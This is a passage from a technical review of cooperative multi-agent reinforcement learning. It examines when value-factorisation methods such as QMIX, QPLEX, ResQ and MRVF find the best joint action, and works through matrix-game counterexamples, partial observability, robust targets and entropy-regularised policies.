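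If the agents already capture together, most of the data is joint captures, and that choice is stable too. Completely random play also favours capturing, which is why QMIX succeeded at this penalty when exploration declined more slowly.

The procedure simplifies real training, in which the greedy joint action can change long before a fit is complete.

### Why Weighted QMIX can abandon the best joint action

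Tao and colleagues found a counterexample for Weighted QMIX in which the best joint action is not a stable point for any α. This seems to contradict Rashid and colleagues' theorem that a small enough α is sufficient. The smaller game below shows how both results can arise.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 4 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 3 | 3 |

The best joint action, (A, A), has weight 1, and the other three each have weight α. Agent 2 should rank A first in any good fit, so whether training reaches (A, A) depends on how agent 1 ranks its actions.

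If agent 1 ranks A first, the fit must value (A, B) at least as highly as (B, B). The payoffs are −12 and 3, so the best compromise gives both −4.5, for a weighted error of 112.5α. If agent 1 ranks B first, the only conflict is between (A, A) and (B, A), whose payoffs are 4 and 3. The fit gives both of them the value

(4 + 3α)/(1 + α)

and has a weighted error of α/(1 + α). This is smaller than 112.5α for every α, so agent 1 chooses B and the team earns 3 instead of 4. The optimistic weights produce the same fit.

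The counterexample depends on a tie between (A, A) and (B, A) for the highest fitted joint value. The best joint action, (A, A), therefore maximises Q_tot, but agent 1 chooses B because its utility is strictly higher for B than for A. Tao and colleagues' example also relies on a fitted joint value with more maximisers than the utilities have. A mixer with strictly positive slopes would not help, because it could come arbitrarily close to this fit with a slightly higher value for (B, A) than for (A, A).

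A weaker form of the theorem holds. For a small enough α, the fitted value of the best joint action must be almost correct, because an error there has full weight. Any joint action with a higher fitted value is then overvalued. Lowering all such values to that of the best joint action keeps the function monotonic and reduces the error, so the fit with the smallest error has no such values. The best joint action is therefore among the maximisers of Q_tot. Rashid and colleagues further conclude that the fit recovers an optimal policy, but this does not follow, at least when each agent acts on its own utilities.

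The practical version of central weighting also gives full weight to the current greedy joint action, so once the agents have moved to (B, A), both (A, A) and (B, A) have full weight. The fit that ranks B first values both at 3.5 and has an error of 0.5, whereas the fit that ranks A first still has an error of 112.5α. The agents therefore stay at (B, A) whenever α is above 1/225, as it was for every value Rashid and colleagues tried. With a smaller α, the procedure would alternate between the two joint actions indefinitely.

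### ResQ and QPLEX

ResQ, a 2022 method, adds a residual to a monotonic function. The residual can only lower the joint value, and the method switches it off at the current greedy joint action. This makes every suboptimal joint action unstable. ResQ can fit any payoffs exactly, and if the same joint action is still greedy after an exact fit, its payoff equals the monotonic function's maximum. Every other joint action's payoff is at most the monotonic function's value there, so none can be higher.

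However, the best joint action is only weakly stable. Suppose the 3×3 game has payoffs of 3 at (B, B) and 5 at (C, C), and the agents have found the payoff of 8 at (A, A). The monotonic part can equal 8 everywhere except at (B, C), where it equals 9. The residual then lowers every entry except (A, A) to its correct payoff, so the total error is zero. But agents that follow their utilities now choose (B, C), where the payoff is 0. Tao and colleagues prove that an alternative fit of this kind always exists, so agents using ResQ can find the best joint action and then lose it.

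With QPLEX, the best joint action is stable, but so are some other joint actions. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, QPLEX has two suboptimal stable points in a game where QMIX easily finds the best joint action. They conclude that a method can guarantee the best outcome from every starting point only if the best joint action is its only stable point and is strongly stable. Weighted QMIX, ResQ and QPLEX do not meet this condition.

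Tao and colleagues don't apply the same test to all three methods, though. For Weighted QMIX and ResQ, they assume that training finds a fit with the smallest possible error. For QPLEX, they require only that gradient descent has stopped. An exact optimiser would bring QPLEX's error to zero in these games, and its greedy joint action would then have to be the best one. QPLEX therefore fails because gradient descent stops before reaching the smallest error. QMIX can fail in the same way, as its training on the 3×3 game showed.

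### Local minima on a fixed loss

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* that such failures affect IGM-complete methods in general. For example, suppose that in the 3×3 game both agents currently give B their highest utility and the data covers all nine joint actions equally. Under IGM, (B, B) must then have the highest joint value. The payoff is 0 for (B, B) and 8 for (A, A), so the best available fit values both at 4 and matches the other seven payoffs exactly, with a total squared error of 32.

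Each agent's utility for B is strictly the highest, so a small change to the network does not alter either agent's choice. The same restriction therefore still applies to the joint value, and no small change can reduce the error. The network is at a local minimum, although the same mixer could reach zero error with different utilities.

For the agents to stop avoiding A, one agent's utility for A must overtake its utility for B while its partner still plays B or C. When the two utilities are equal, IGM requires the joint action in which only that agent plays A, which pays −12, to tie for the highest joint value. The error at that point is at least about 205. If training starts with both agents avoiding A and an error below 205, gradient descent with small steps therefore cannot reach the right joint action.

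The same construction works for every joint action except the best. The starting points in Ye and colleagues' proof are the local minima themselves, so their theorem does not establish how large a region leads to those minima or how often random starting weights fall in it. QPLEX found the 8 in the 3×3 game when Wang and colleagues trained it on random play. Its implementation also blocks part of the training signal, and Ye and colleagues think this helps it leave local minima, though it is not guaranteed to do so.

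They found a game in which it does not escape:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | −20 | 10 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 10 | 9 |

At first, QPLEX is likely to prefer (B, B), which has a reward of 9. Its joint values for the three good joint actions then stay near 29/3, the average of their rewards of 10, 10 and 9, with the value for (B, B) slightly higher than the other two.

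Methods that train policies directly have a similar problem. Ye and colleagues proved that, with these methods, a region of starting points leads to a worse result. In their example, two agents earn 10, 5 or 1 by matching on one of three actions and lose 30 if they fail to match. Once both have settled on the action worth 5, if either tries the action worth 10 more often, they first incur more penalties. In the 3×3 game, MAPPO, a widely used method of this type, learned to spread its choices over B and C and earned 0.

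Their remedy is to let agents choose one after another during training, each seeing the choices already made. This turns the team's decision into a sequence of decisions by a single agent. In the 3×3 game, agent 2 learns a separate reply to each of agent 1's actions. Its best reply to A gives 8, so agent 1 learns a value of 8 for A instead of an average over its partner's behaviour. Afterwards, the method trains separate policies to imitate the sequence.

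If every agent sees the full state, the method keeps any optimality guarantee of the underlying single-agent algorithm, because each agent can work out what the earlier ones will do. With partial views, the separate policies can only approximate the sequence. Ye and colleagues tested the method on ten 5×5 games at once, five designed to be difficult and five random. It found the best joint action in all ten. None of VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX and two policy-based methods did. It also beat MAPPO on four of the six StarCraft maps they highlight, with three runs per map.

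### Multi-round factorisation

Tao and colleagues argue that it is almost impossible to design a single loss whose only stable point is the best joint action. Their method, multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), instead lets agents choose several times before acting and uses each choice to change the targets for the next round.

MRVF trains an unrestricted joint value Q̂, like the second network in Weighted QMIX, and fits a monotonic mixer to targets derived from it. In the first round, the targets are the values of Q̂. In round k, they are

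max( Q̂(h, a) − Q̂(h, âₖ₋₁), 0 )

where âₖ₋₁ is the greedy joint action of the previous round. Everything no better than the previous choice gets a target of zero, and everything better gets the size of the improvement.

The 3×3 game with payoffs of 3 for (B, B) and 5 for (C, C) shows the effect. With equal weights, the best monotonic fit peaks at (C, C). The next round subtracts 5 and sets the negative results to zero.

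| Joint action | First-round target | Second-round target |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 8 | 3 |
| (B, B) | 3 | 0 |
| (C, C) | 5 | 0 |
| One agent plays A | −12 | 0 |
| (B, C) or (C, B) | 0 | 0 |

Clipping removes both the attraction of (C, C) and the penalties around (A, A). The second-round targets are monotonic, so a mixer can match them exactly with A ranked first. In a third round, every target would be zero, so the round could return any joint action. The agents therefore stop when a round does not increase Q̂, and use the joint action from the previous round.

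The supporting theorem assumes that the monotonic fit is exact and that the whole team occasionally plays a random joint action, instead of each agent exploring separately. If the team does this rarely enough, a joint action with the lowest target cannot be a stable point. Every joint action that is no better than the previous choice has the lowest target, so the agents can settle only on a better one.

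But the theorem does not ensure that the procedure settles on a joint action. In the matching game, which pays 1 for (A, A) and (B, B) and 0 otherwise, suppose the previous round chose (A, B) and the current greedy joint action is (B, A). Clipping then leaves the payoffs unchanged. Almost all the data comes from (B, A), and the best fit gives it 0 and the other three joint actions 2/3. This fit's error is about a third smaller than that of any fit leading to (A, A) or (B, B). The utilities in this fit select (A, B), which also pays 0, and by symmetry the next step leads back to (B, A). The procedure alternates between these two joint actions forever, although neither is stable. Ordinary training may escape such a cycle because it changes the data before each fit is complete, but the guarantee of improvement does not cover this case.

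### Tests of multi-round factorisation

Tao and colleagues first used randomly generated "risk-reward" games. Each agent's actions have individual rewards, and a hidden relabelling determines which actions match. If all agents choose matching actions, the team receives the sum of their rewards. Otherwise, it loses that sum. With three agents and five actions each, only five of the 125 joint actions give a positive payoff.

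In these games, QMIX and NA²Q, a newer monotonic method, ended near the smallest positive payoff. An agent's action matches only one of the 25 combinations its partners can play, so under random play its least valuable action usually has the best average. QTRAN and Weighted QMIX reached intermediate payoffs, and MRVF consistently reached the highest. With five agents and five actions, the existing methods rarely earned a positive payoff, while MRVF usually still earned the highest. With five agents and eight actions, only eight of the 32,768 joint actions have positive payoffs, and MRVF also performed poorly, though better than the others.

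In predator-prey with eight agents, every method did well when lone capture attempts were not penalized. At penalties of 2 and 5, most existing methods learned not to capture and finished with returns near zero. Weighted QMIX did well only at the penalty of 2, and ResQ's results fluctuated widely. MRVF had the best results at all three settings. A version of MRVF with several rounds but unclipped targets did worse in both predator-prey and the risk-reward games, so using several rounds does not alone explain the improvement.

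In predator-prey, the second round's share of final decisions also grew with the penalty, from about 30% without one to nearly half at the largest. On StarCraft, its share was typically around 20%. The third round supplied only about 5% in either environment.

The next table counts the original StarCraft scenarios in which each method had the best or worst final win rate. Methods within 0.05 of each other count as tied.

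| Method | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| MRVF | 6 | 0 |
| NA²Q | 4 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ | 3 | 1 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

The two monotonic methods did well here, and MRVF with a single round performed only slightly worse than the full version. Tao and colleagues attribute the small gain from further rounds to the extra information agents receive about one another's intentions, not to better handling of non-monotonic payoffs. On SMACv2, MRVF had slightly higher returns than QMIX and similar win rates.

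Needing this information is also the method's main drawback. In every round after the first, each agent needs the team's joint action from the previous round. To decide when to stop, the team also has to evaluate Q̂ while acting, and on most of the StarCraft maps Q̂ takes the global state as input. QMIX agents need none of this once training ends. Tao and colleagues describe MRVF as a possible form of communication, and it suits teams that can communicate at every step. Its lead over QMIX therefore comes from both better training and better information during play. Each decision also takes more computation, roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

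### Removing the constraint on the mixer

Hu and colleagues take the opposite approach, removing the requirement that QMIX's mixing weights be non-negative and adding no other structure to enforce IGM. Their agents still act on their own utilities, unlike the agents Li and colleagues trained with ConcaveQ, which follow separate policies. Hu and colleagues hope that near-greedy exploration will bring the utilities and the joint value into agreement.

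The full method makes two other changes. Without IGM, the agents' highest-utility actions are no longer guaranteed to give the highest joint value at the next step, so QMIX's usual target is unreliable. Hu and colleagues instead use a SARSA-style target, based on the value of the next joint action the agents actually took, and average targets computed over different numbers of future steps. They also reward agents for reaching unfamiliar states. They train one network to predict the output of a second, fixed random network, and add the prediction error to the team reward. This error is larger in states the first network has rarely seen.

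They tried the new mixer and targets on two matrix games, with epsilon-greedy exploration instead of the usual random play. Game A is the 3×3 game with the best payoff raised from 8 to 12. Game B has these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The unconstrained method learned every payoff in both games, and its utilities ranked action A first for both agents. QMIX chose joint actions worth 0 in Game A and 10 in Game B.

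Game A is easier than the original 3×3 game. Its best payoff of 12 gives all three actions the same average payoff against a random partner, so random play does not lead agents to avoid action A. Game B is a better test because action C averages 10 and action A only 7.3.

QTRAN and QPLEX also ranked A first in both games, so they would earn 12 as well. Hu and colleagues count QPLEX as a failure because it misjudged other joint actions, in one case valuing a payoff of 10 at about −431. These errors don't change what greedy agents do. QPLEX's mixer is IGM-complete, so the errors reflect a poor fit away from its preferred joint action rather than a limit on what it can represent. In these two games, removing the constraint led to better choices than QMIX's, but not better than QPLEX's or QTRAN's.

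### The claim that wrong solutions are unstable

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about points where the joint value matches every payoff exactly. Some of these points violate IGM, so the agents' greedy joint action is not the best one. According to the theorem, the points that violate IGM are saddles under near-greedy exploration, so the loss falls in some direction and training moves away from them. Only solutions that satisfy IGM would then be stable.

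This cannot be right for the loss they analyse, which is

L = Σ μ(a) ( y(a) − Q_tot(a) )²

where y(a) is the payoff of joint action a and μ(a) is the probability that the agents play it. They replace epsilon-greedy exploration with a softmax of the utilities so that μ is smooth, which also makes every probability positive. The loss is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it is never negative. At a point where every payoff matches, it is exactly zero. Each such point is therefore a global minimum, whether or not it satisfies IGM, and the loss cannot fall in any direction from it.

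Calculating the curvature gives the same answer. The probabilities change with the utilities, but every term containing such a change is multiplied by an error, and all the errors are zero. What remains in any direction is

2 Σ μ(a) × (slope of Q_tot(a) in that direction)²

which cannot be negative. Hu and colleagues' appendix reaches a squared expression of this kind when it proves that points satisfying IGM are stable. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether IGM holds.

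The proof for points that violate IGM instead assumes that changing one agent's action towards the best joint action always raises the payoff. This is false in Game A, where the payoff falls from 0 to −12 if both agents play B and one switches to A.

A concrete wrong solution is easy to construct. Leave out action C, give each agent a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B, and use the mixer

Q_tot = 12 − 24(Q_1 + Q_2) + 36 Q_1Q_2

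This gives 12 when both play A, −12 when only one does and 0 when both play B, so it matches Game A exactly. Both agents choose B and earn 0. The loss is zero, so training doesn't change the utilities. After a small disturbance, both agents still prefer B, and gradient descent returns the loss to zero.

The analysis also treats exploration differently from the algorithm. It differentiates the loss through the probabilities μ, as if training adjusted the utilities partly to make badly fitted joint actions less common, whereas the algorithm treats its stored data as fixed and adjusts only the fit. Some other feature of training, perhaps the starting weights or the order in which the agents try joint actions, must explain why the learned utilities were right in the two matrix games.

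### What the larger experiments show

Hu and colleagues tested the full method on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five runs each. The StarCraft maps pitted three units against five, six against 24, and eight against nine. The football tasks were a three-player attack on one defender and a goalkeeper, an easier counterattack, and a harder one. The researchers report that the method clearly outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN. In football, it improved slowly at first and then sharply. They interpret this as an escape from saddle points, but the theorem behind this interpretation does not hold, and many other processes could produce such a curve.

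The extended version of the paper adds tests of individual changes. When Hu and colleagues removed only the monotonicity constraint, performance was very poor on the map with eight units against nine. Spreading the decline in ε over 500,000 steps instead of 50,000 did not improve performance. They conclude that monotonicity helps in most cases under QMIX's standard training. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that near-greedy exploration corrects the utilities by itself.

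Hu and colleagues also added the exploration bonus and the SARSA-style targets to ordinary QMIX. Neither consistently helped, and the bonus tended to slow learning. The gains therefore seem to depend on combining an unconstrained mixer with training adapted to it, not simply on adding one of these changes to any mixer. They discuss the two additions to QMIX separately, so it is unclear how a monotonic mixer would do with both at once. The comparisons with QPLEX and QTRAN are even less informative, because those methods had neither addition.

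The advantage disappeared on two other StarCraft maps. With five marines against six, the unconstrained method learned more slowly than QMIX and ended at a similar level. In a larger battle between mixed units, all the methods except QTRAN had very similar learning curves.

The experiments show that a team can learn good behaviour on several difficult tasks without a built-in guarantee that the agents' utilities agree with the joint value. Hu and colleagues measured win rates, not how often the greedy joint action maximised Q_tot, so the experiments do not show how closely the two agreed on those tasks.

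## What hidden information and changed conditions do to agreement

Better mixers and training cannot give an agent information it lacks. If situations look the same to an agent but require different actions, the agent will rank its actions the same way in all of them, and that ranking will be wrong in some.

### One ranking for two states

Suppose a road is clear with probability 0.6 and blocked with probability 0.4, and agent 1 can't tell which. If agent 1 drives on (action A), the team gains 1 on a clear road and loses 10 on a blocked one. If it waits (action B), it adds nothing. Agent 2 adds 1 to the payoff by playing A and nothing by playing B, whether the road is clear or blocked.

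| Agent 1, agent 2 | Clear | Blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2 | −9 | −2.4 |
| A, B | 1 | −10 | −3.4 |
| B, A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In either state alone, the payoffs are a sum of one term per agent, so even VDN could represent them. But the best joint action is (A, A) when the road is clear and (B, A) when it is blocked, and agent 1 cannot see the road, so it must rank its actions the same way in both states. The team can then earn at most 1 on average, by having agent 1 always wait, compared with 1.6 if the team could see the road.

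Whether any utilities can satisfy IGM here depends on whether agent 2 sees the road. If neither agent sees it, the joint history contains no information about it, and the joint value is the average in the last column. Utilities that rank B first for agent 1 and A first for agent 2 then satisfy IGM, and the team does as well as it can with the information it has.

If agent 2 does see the road, the joint history reveals the state. IGM then requires agent 1 to rank A first when the road is clear and B first when it is blocked, although its own history is the same in both cases. No utilities can do this unless agent 2 tells agent 1 what it sees. Without that communication, even an IGM-complete mixer cannot represent the true joint value.

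### Lossy decomposition

In *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Jin and Tang (2022) split IGM into two steps. The first divides the joint value Q_tot(s, a) into a value Q_i(s, a_i) for each agent, which still depends on the global state s. The second replaces the state with each agent's own history. They call the decomposition lossy if, in some state, the agents' greedy joint action differs from the one that maximises Q_tot(s, a).

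Their proof that such losses exist uses two states that produce the same observations. If the decomposition were lossless in both, the same joint action would have to be best in both, and for some joint values it is not. Their further claim that a shared best action is "impossible in practical applications" is too strong. In the road example, Agent 2's best action is A in both states, and a hidden difference does harm only when it changes what an agent should do.

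Hong and colleagues also argue that the loss accumulates. Each training target includes the joint value at the next step, so an error there carries back to earlier steps, multiplied by the discount factor γ at each step. If the decomposition added the same error e at every step, the total over a long episode would approach e/(1 − γ), or 100e when γ is 0.99.

Their remedy, IGM-DA, trains two sets of agents. Experts see the global state and learn by ordinary value decomposition, while learners see only their own observations and learn to copy the experts. The learners play the episodes, and the experts supply the action they would have taken in each situation, a procedure called DAgger. This gives the learners guidance in situations that only their own mistakes lead to, which the experts' own episodes would not cover. The experts' targets don't depend on the learners' values, so the loss from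 hidden information occurs once, during copying, and does not build up.

The road example shows how much reward this can lose. Hong and colleagues prove that the best imitation scores each action by how often the expert chose it. An expert drives on 60% of the time, so the learner always drives on, and the team averages −2.4 instead of 1. Driving on is worthwhile only if the probability that the road is clear is above 10/11 (about 0.91), but the learner drives on whenever it is above 0.5, because the score doesn't include how much reward each mistake loses.

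The experts' values are also too optimistic for the learners. An expert assigns a value of 1.6 to reaching the road, but the learners cannot earn that much. If an earlier choice offered a guaranteed 1.3 as an alternative to the road, the expert would choose the road and the learners would copy that choice.

Hong and colleagues tested IGM-DA on six StarCraft battles with the agents' sight range cut from 9 to 0, so each agent could observe only its own attributes and available actions. The researchers added imitation to QMIX, QPLEX and DMIX, a variant of QMIX that learns a distribution of returns instead of only their average.

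| Method | Average win rate alone | Average win rate with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 47.8% | 68.9% |
| QPLEX | 41.0% | 63.1% |
| DMIX | 50.4% | 67.0% |

The gains varied greatly. With three units against five, QMIX's win rate rose from 1.9% to 43.9%, but with eight marines on each side it was already 98.3% and barely changed. At the normal sight range, imitation did not reliably help. It improved results with five marines against six but worsened them with three units against five, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the burden of the extra training.

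This pattern fits the claim that hidden information causes the loss. It is weaker evidence that accumulated error is the reason, since copying a well-informed teacher may be easier than learning from rewards. A single agent can have the same difficulty. In a small maze where the agent knew only which group of squares it was in, ordinary Q-learning found no route to the goal, but the imitation method did.

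### Averaging over the states

Hong and colleagues compare the agents with a team that sees everything. *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a standard that takes the team's limited information into account. Its state-based form of IGM requires that

argmax E[ Q_tot(h, s, a) | h ] = ( argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(h_n, a_n) )

where E[ · | h ] averages over the possible states s, weighted by their probability given the joint history h. When neither agent sees the road, this average is the last column of the payoff table, and a team whose first agent always waits satisfies the condition. The same team is lossy by Hong and colleagues' definition. When agent 2 sees the road, the joint history leaves only one possible state, so averaging doesn't help.

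The definition matters because the theory of value decomposition uses histories, whereas most code gives the mixer the global state. Baisero and colleagues cite the versions of QMIX in three widely used libraries, PyMARL, PyMARL2 and JaxMARL, as examples. Giving the mixer the state looks risky, because a joint value that peaks at (A, A) on a clear road might train agent 1 to drive on when it cannot see the road.

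QMIX avoids this because its monotonic mixer makes the same greedy joint action maximise Q_tot in every state. A joint action that is best in every state is also best in any average over states, so the state-based condition holds. The same reasoning applies to QPLEX, whose weights on the advantages are positive in every state, but not to Weighted QMIX, whose second value network can peak at different joint actions in different states.

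The state can't change which joint action maximises Q_tot, but it affects the learned values. Suppose QMIX fits the road payoffs with all four joint actions equally common. If agent 1 ranks A first, the squared error is 100 on the blocked road, or 40 after weighting by the state's probability. If it ranks B first, the error is 1 on the clear road, or 0.6 after weighting. The best fit therefore ranks B first, so agent 1 waits, which is the right choice. Unlike imitation, the fit depends on the size of the payoffs.

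On a clear road, however, the fit cannot assign (A, A) a higher value than (B, A), so it assigns both 1.5. Averaged over the two states, the value of the greedy joint action, (B, A), is 1.3, although its average payoff is only 1. A mixer without the state would fit the average payoffs and give it a value of 1. Training carries the excess of 0.3 back to earlier decisions, though the excess shrinks as the agents explore less and (B, A) comes to dominate the data.

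*On Stateful Value Factorization* also tested how much the state contributes, by replacing it with random noise or a constant. The tests used three battles from SMACLite, a lighter version of the StarCraft benchmark, with ten runs per method. QMIX's average returns fell from about 16 out of a possible 20 in each battle to between 8 and 13.

After the researchers retuned the training settings on one of the battles, QMIX reached 14.5 with noise and 14.7 with a constant, against 15.8 with the state. QPLEX did better without the state, reaching 18.0 with noise and 18.3 with a constant, against 16.2 with the state. They conclude that there may be better inputs than the state, but the evidence comes mainly from this one battle, and both methods did best with the state in the other two.

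### Why state-only QPLEX is incomplete

The usual implementation of QPLEX computes its weights and shifts from the state alone, which preserves IGM but not completeness. A small case shows what is lost. Suppose each agent remembers a private signal, red or green, that has left no trace in the current state. The agents' later actions will follow these signals and succeed only if the signals match, so the highest joint value is 1 for matching signals and 0 otherwise. One current action is best for each agent in all four cases, so IGM is easy to satisfy. In state-only QPLEX with two agents, the highest joint value is

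w_1(s) V_1(h_1) + w_2(s) V_2(h_2) + b(s)

where V_i is agent i's highest utility. In a given state, this is a sum of one term per agent. With any such sum, the values for red–red and green–green must add up to the same total as those for red–green and green–red. Here the totals are 2 and 0, so state-only QPLEX cannot represent the values. If b could depend on the joint history, it could supply the 1 or 0 directly.

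The weights on the advantages must also depend on the joint history, because how much a poor action lowers the joint value may depend on whether the signals match. The 2024 preprint of *On Stateful Value Factorization* introduced DuelMIX, which used the joint history only for the highest joint value, and called the method complete. The version published in 2025 also uses the joint history for the advantage weights.

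Baisero and colleagues show that QFIX regains completeness for joint values averaged over states if its networks receive both the history and the state. Their proof uses networks whose outputs don't depend on the state.

With state-only networks, QFIX is more restricted than QPLEX because its highest joint value is b(s), which cannot depend on the agents' memories. Q+FIX adds the joint value of VDN or QMIX, which does depend on them. QFIX and Q+FIX are therefore equivalent only when b can use the joint history, and this may partly explain why Q+FIX performed better.

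### When separate caution fails

Training can also mislead agents if the environment later changes. A common response is to choose the action with the best worst case across a set of possible environments, called models. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) extend IGM to this setting. The robust joint value of a joint action is its lowest joint value across the models, and robust IGM requires the agents' greedy joint action to maximise it.

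An obvious approach is for each agent to use the lowest value of its own utility. Qu and colleagues give an example, with two models and two actions per agent, in which this fails. The agents' utilities are:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2 plays A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 plays B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

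In both models, the joint value is the sum of the utilities:

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A, B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B, A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B, B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If each agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case utility for itself, agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A. This guarantees the team 0.6, although (A, A) and (B, B) both guarantee 0.7. Agent 1 rejects A because A gives it a utility of 0 in model 1, but agent 2's A is worth most in that same model, so the team would not suffer.

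Qu and colleagues have all agents take their utilities from one shared model, the one that is worst for the team's best robust joint action. They prove that this gives robust IGM if every model in the set has utilities satisfying IGM and the set is "rectangular", meaning that the environment can take its worst form separately for each history and joint action.

Their own example does not meet the second condition, and the solution fails on it. Model 1's utilities select (B, A), which guarantees only 0.6, and model 2's select (A, B), which guarantees only 0.4. A rectangular set would also include a third model whose joint values are those in the worst-case column. The agents must take their utilities from this model, which is the worst for every joint action. Robust IGM then reduces to ordinary IGM in that model.

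The third model is also harder to represent. Agent 1 does better with A if agent 2 plays A (0.7 against 0.6) and with B if agent 2 plays B (0.7 against 0.4), so the worst case is non-monotonic even though both original models are additive. Preparing for the worst case can therefore turn a task that VDN represents exactly into one that even QMIX cannot represent.

In practice, the algorithms do not search for a worst model but make the training targets more pessimistic. In the simpler version, the environment may send the team to a failure state worth nothing with probability ρ, so the target becomes

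y = r + γ(1 − ρ) Q_tot(h′, â′)

where â′ is the greedy joint action at the next step. This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. The other version, based on a measure called total variation, moves up to a fraction ρ of the probability from the best next outcomes to the worst.

The main experiments used simulated heating and cooling of buildings. Qu and colleagues trained agents in one climate and season and tested them in another, with five runs per method. The table gives the normalised returns when both climate and season changed.

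| Method | Ordinary targets | Failure-state targets | Total-variation targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.440 | 0.551 | 0.627 |
| QMIX | 0.478 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| QTRAN | 0.654 | 0.682 | 0.733 |

Pessimistic targets clearly helped VDN, but QMIX's gains were smaller than the standard errors of about 0.05 to 0.08. An earlier robust method, trained on several environments, reached 0.624 with VDN, almost the same as the total-variation version. With QMIX and QTRAN, however, the earlier method did worse than ordinary training. When only the season changed, the total-variation version improved returns by 0.02 to 0.05.

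In a StarCraft battle with noise added to the enemy positions that agents observed, small values of ρ raised the win rates of VDN and QMIX, while large values made the agents too cautious and lowered their win rates. These results support pessimistic targets more than robust IGM itself, because the experiments did not include individually cautious agents.

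## How random policies drift from the utilities they are trained on

An agent that always takes its highest-utility action cannot depart from the ranking its utilities give. Many methods instead train agents to sample actions from learned probabilities, so that the team tries more joint actions. The utilities then no longer determine what an agent does, and its policy can stop matching their ranking.

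### Rewarding randomness

Maximum-entropy learning adds a bonus for randomness to the return. In the team version that Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use, the agents maximise the expected total of

r + α Σ_i H(π_i)

over all time steps. H(π_i) is the entropy of agent i's policy, −Σ π_i(a) log π_i(a). It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest, at log k, when all k actions are equally likely. The temperature α sets how much reward a unit of randomness is worth. At α = 0 the objective is the ordinary return.

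For a single decision-maker choosing once among actions with values Q(a), the best policy under this objective is a softmax:

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In longer tasks Q also includes the bonuses still to come. An action that leads another by 8 is about 3,000 times as likely at α = 1, but only 2.2 times as likely at α = 10.

A softmax policy can help teams explore because it favours actions that look promising without ruling any out, whereas epsilon-greedy exploration picks terrible actions as often as nearly optimal ones. Liu and colleagues argue that without the bonus, methods that train policies directly settle quickly on a nearby equilibrium, because any agent that deviates alone lowers the team's reward.

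The bonus also changes the agents' objective, so the policy they converge to may be biased, as *Divergence-Regularized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2022) points out. Suppose one choice leads to three actions that each give a reward of 1, and another leads to one action with a reward of 1.5 and two with a reward of 0. At α = 1, the first choice is worth 1 + log 3, or about 2.1, and the second about 1.9, so the agent favors the first even though its best reward is lower.

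### Independent policies can match only a sum

A central controller could apply the softmax to the joint value and draw whole joint actions from it. Agents that act separately cannot, in general. Their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add:

log π(a) = log π_1(a_1) + … + log π_n(a_n)

Under the softmax, log π(a) equals Q_tot(a)/α minus a constant. The agents' policies can match this for every joint action only if Q_tot is a sum of one term per agent, as VDN assumes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ME-IGM* that earlier maximum-entropy methods implicitly force the joint value into this form. Strictly, the limit applies to the policies. A method can learn a joint value that is not a sum, but its agents' policies then can't reproduce the softmax of that value.

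Neither the payoffs of the 3×3 game nor the monotonic payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8 can be written as a sum of one term per agent, so independent policies cannot match the softmax in either game.

Training therefore looks for the independent policies closest to the softmax, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a one-step game this amounts to maximising the average payoff plus the entropy bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that when no agent can improve this objective by changing only its own policy, every policy has the form

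π_i(a_i) ∝ exp( average of Q(a_i, a_−i) over the partners' actions / α )

This is the average that leads independent learners astray, and in the 3×3 game it favours A only above the threshold of 0.375. If both agents play A with probability p and split the rest evenly between B and C, the condition becomes

log( 2p / (1 − p) ) = (32p − 12)/α

At every temperature, this equation has a solution with p below one third. Agents that start at random and take turns updating end up at such a solution. The table compares these agents with a central controller.

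| Temperature α | Controller's probability of (A, A) | Each independent agent's probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | below 0.00001 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

At α = 5 a better solution exists, in which each agent plays A about 95% of the time, but agents that start at random do not reach it. Above α ≈ 6.75 that solution no longer exists. Even without any learning error, the closest independent policies then rank A last, although the softmax they approximate still ranks (A, A) first.

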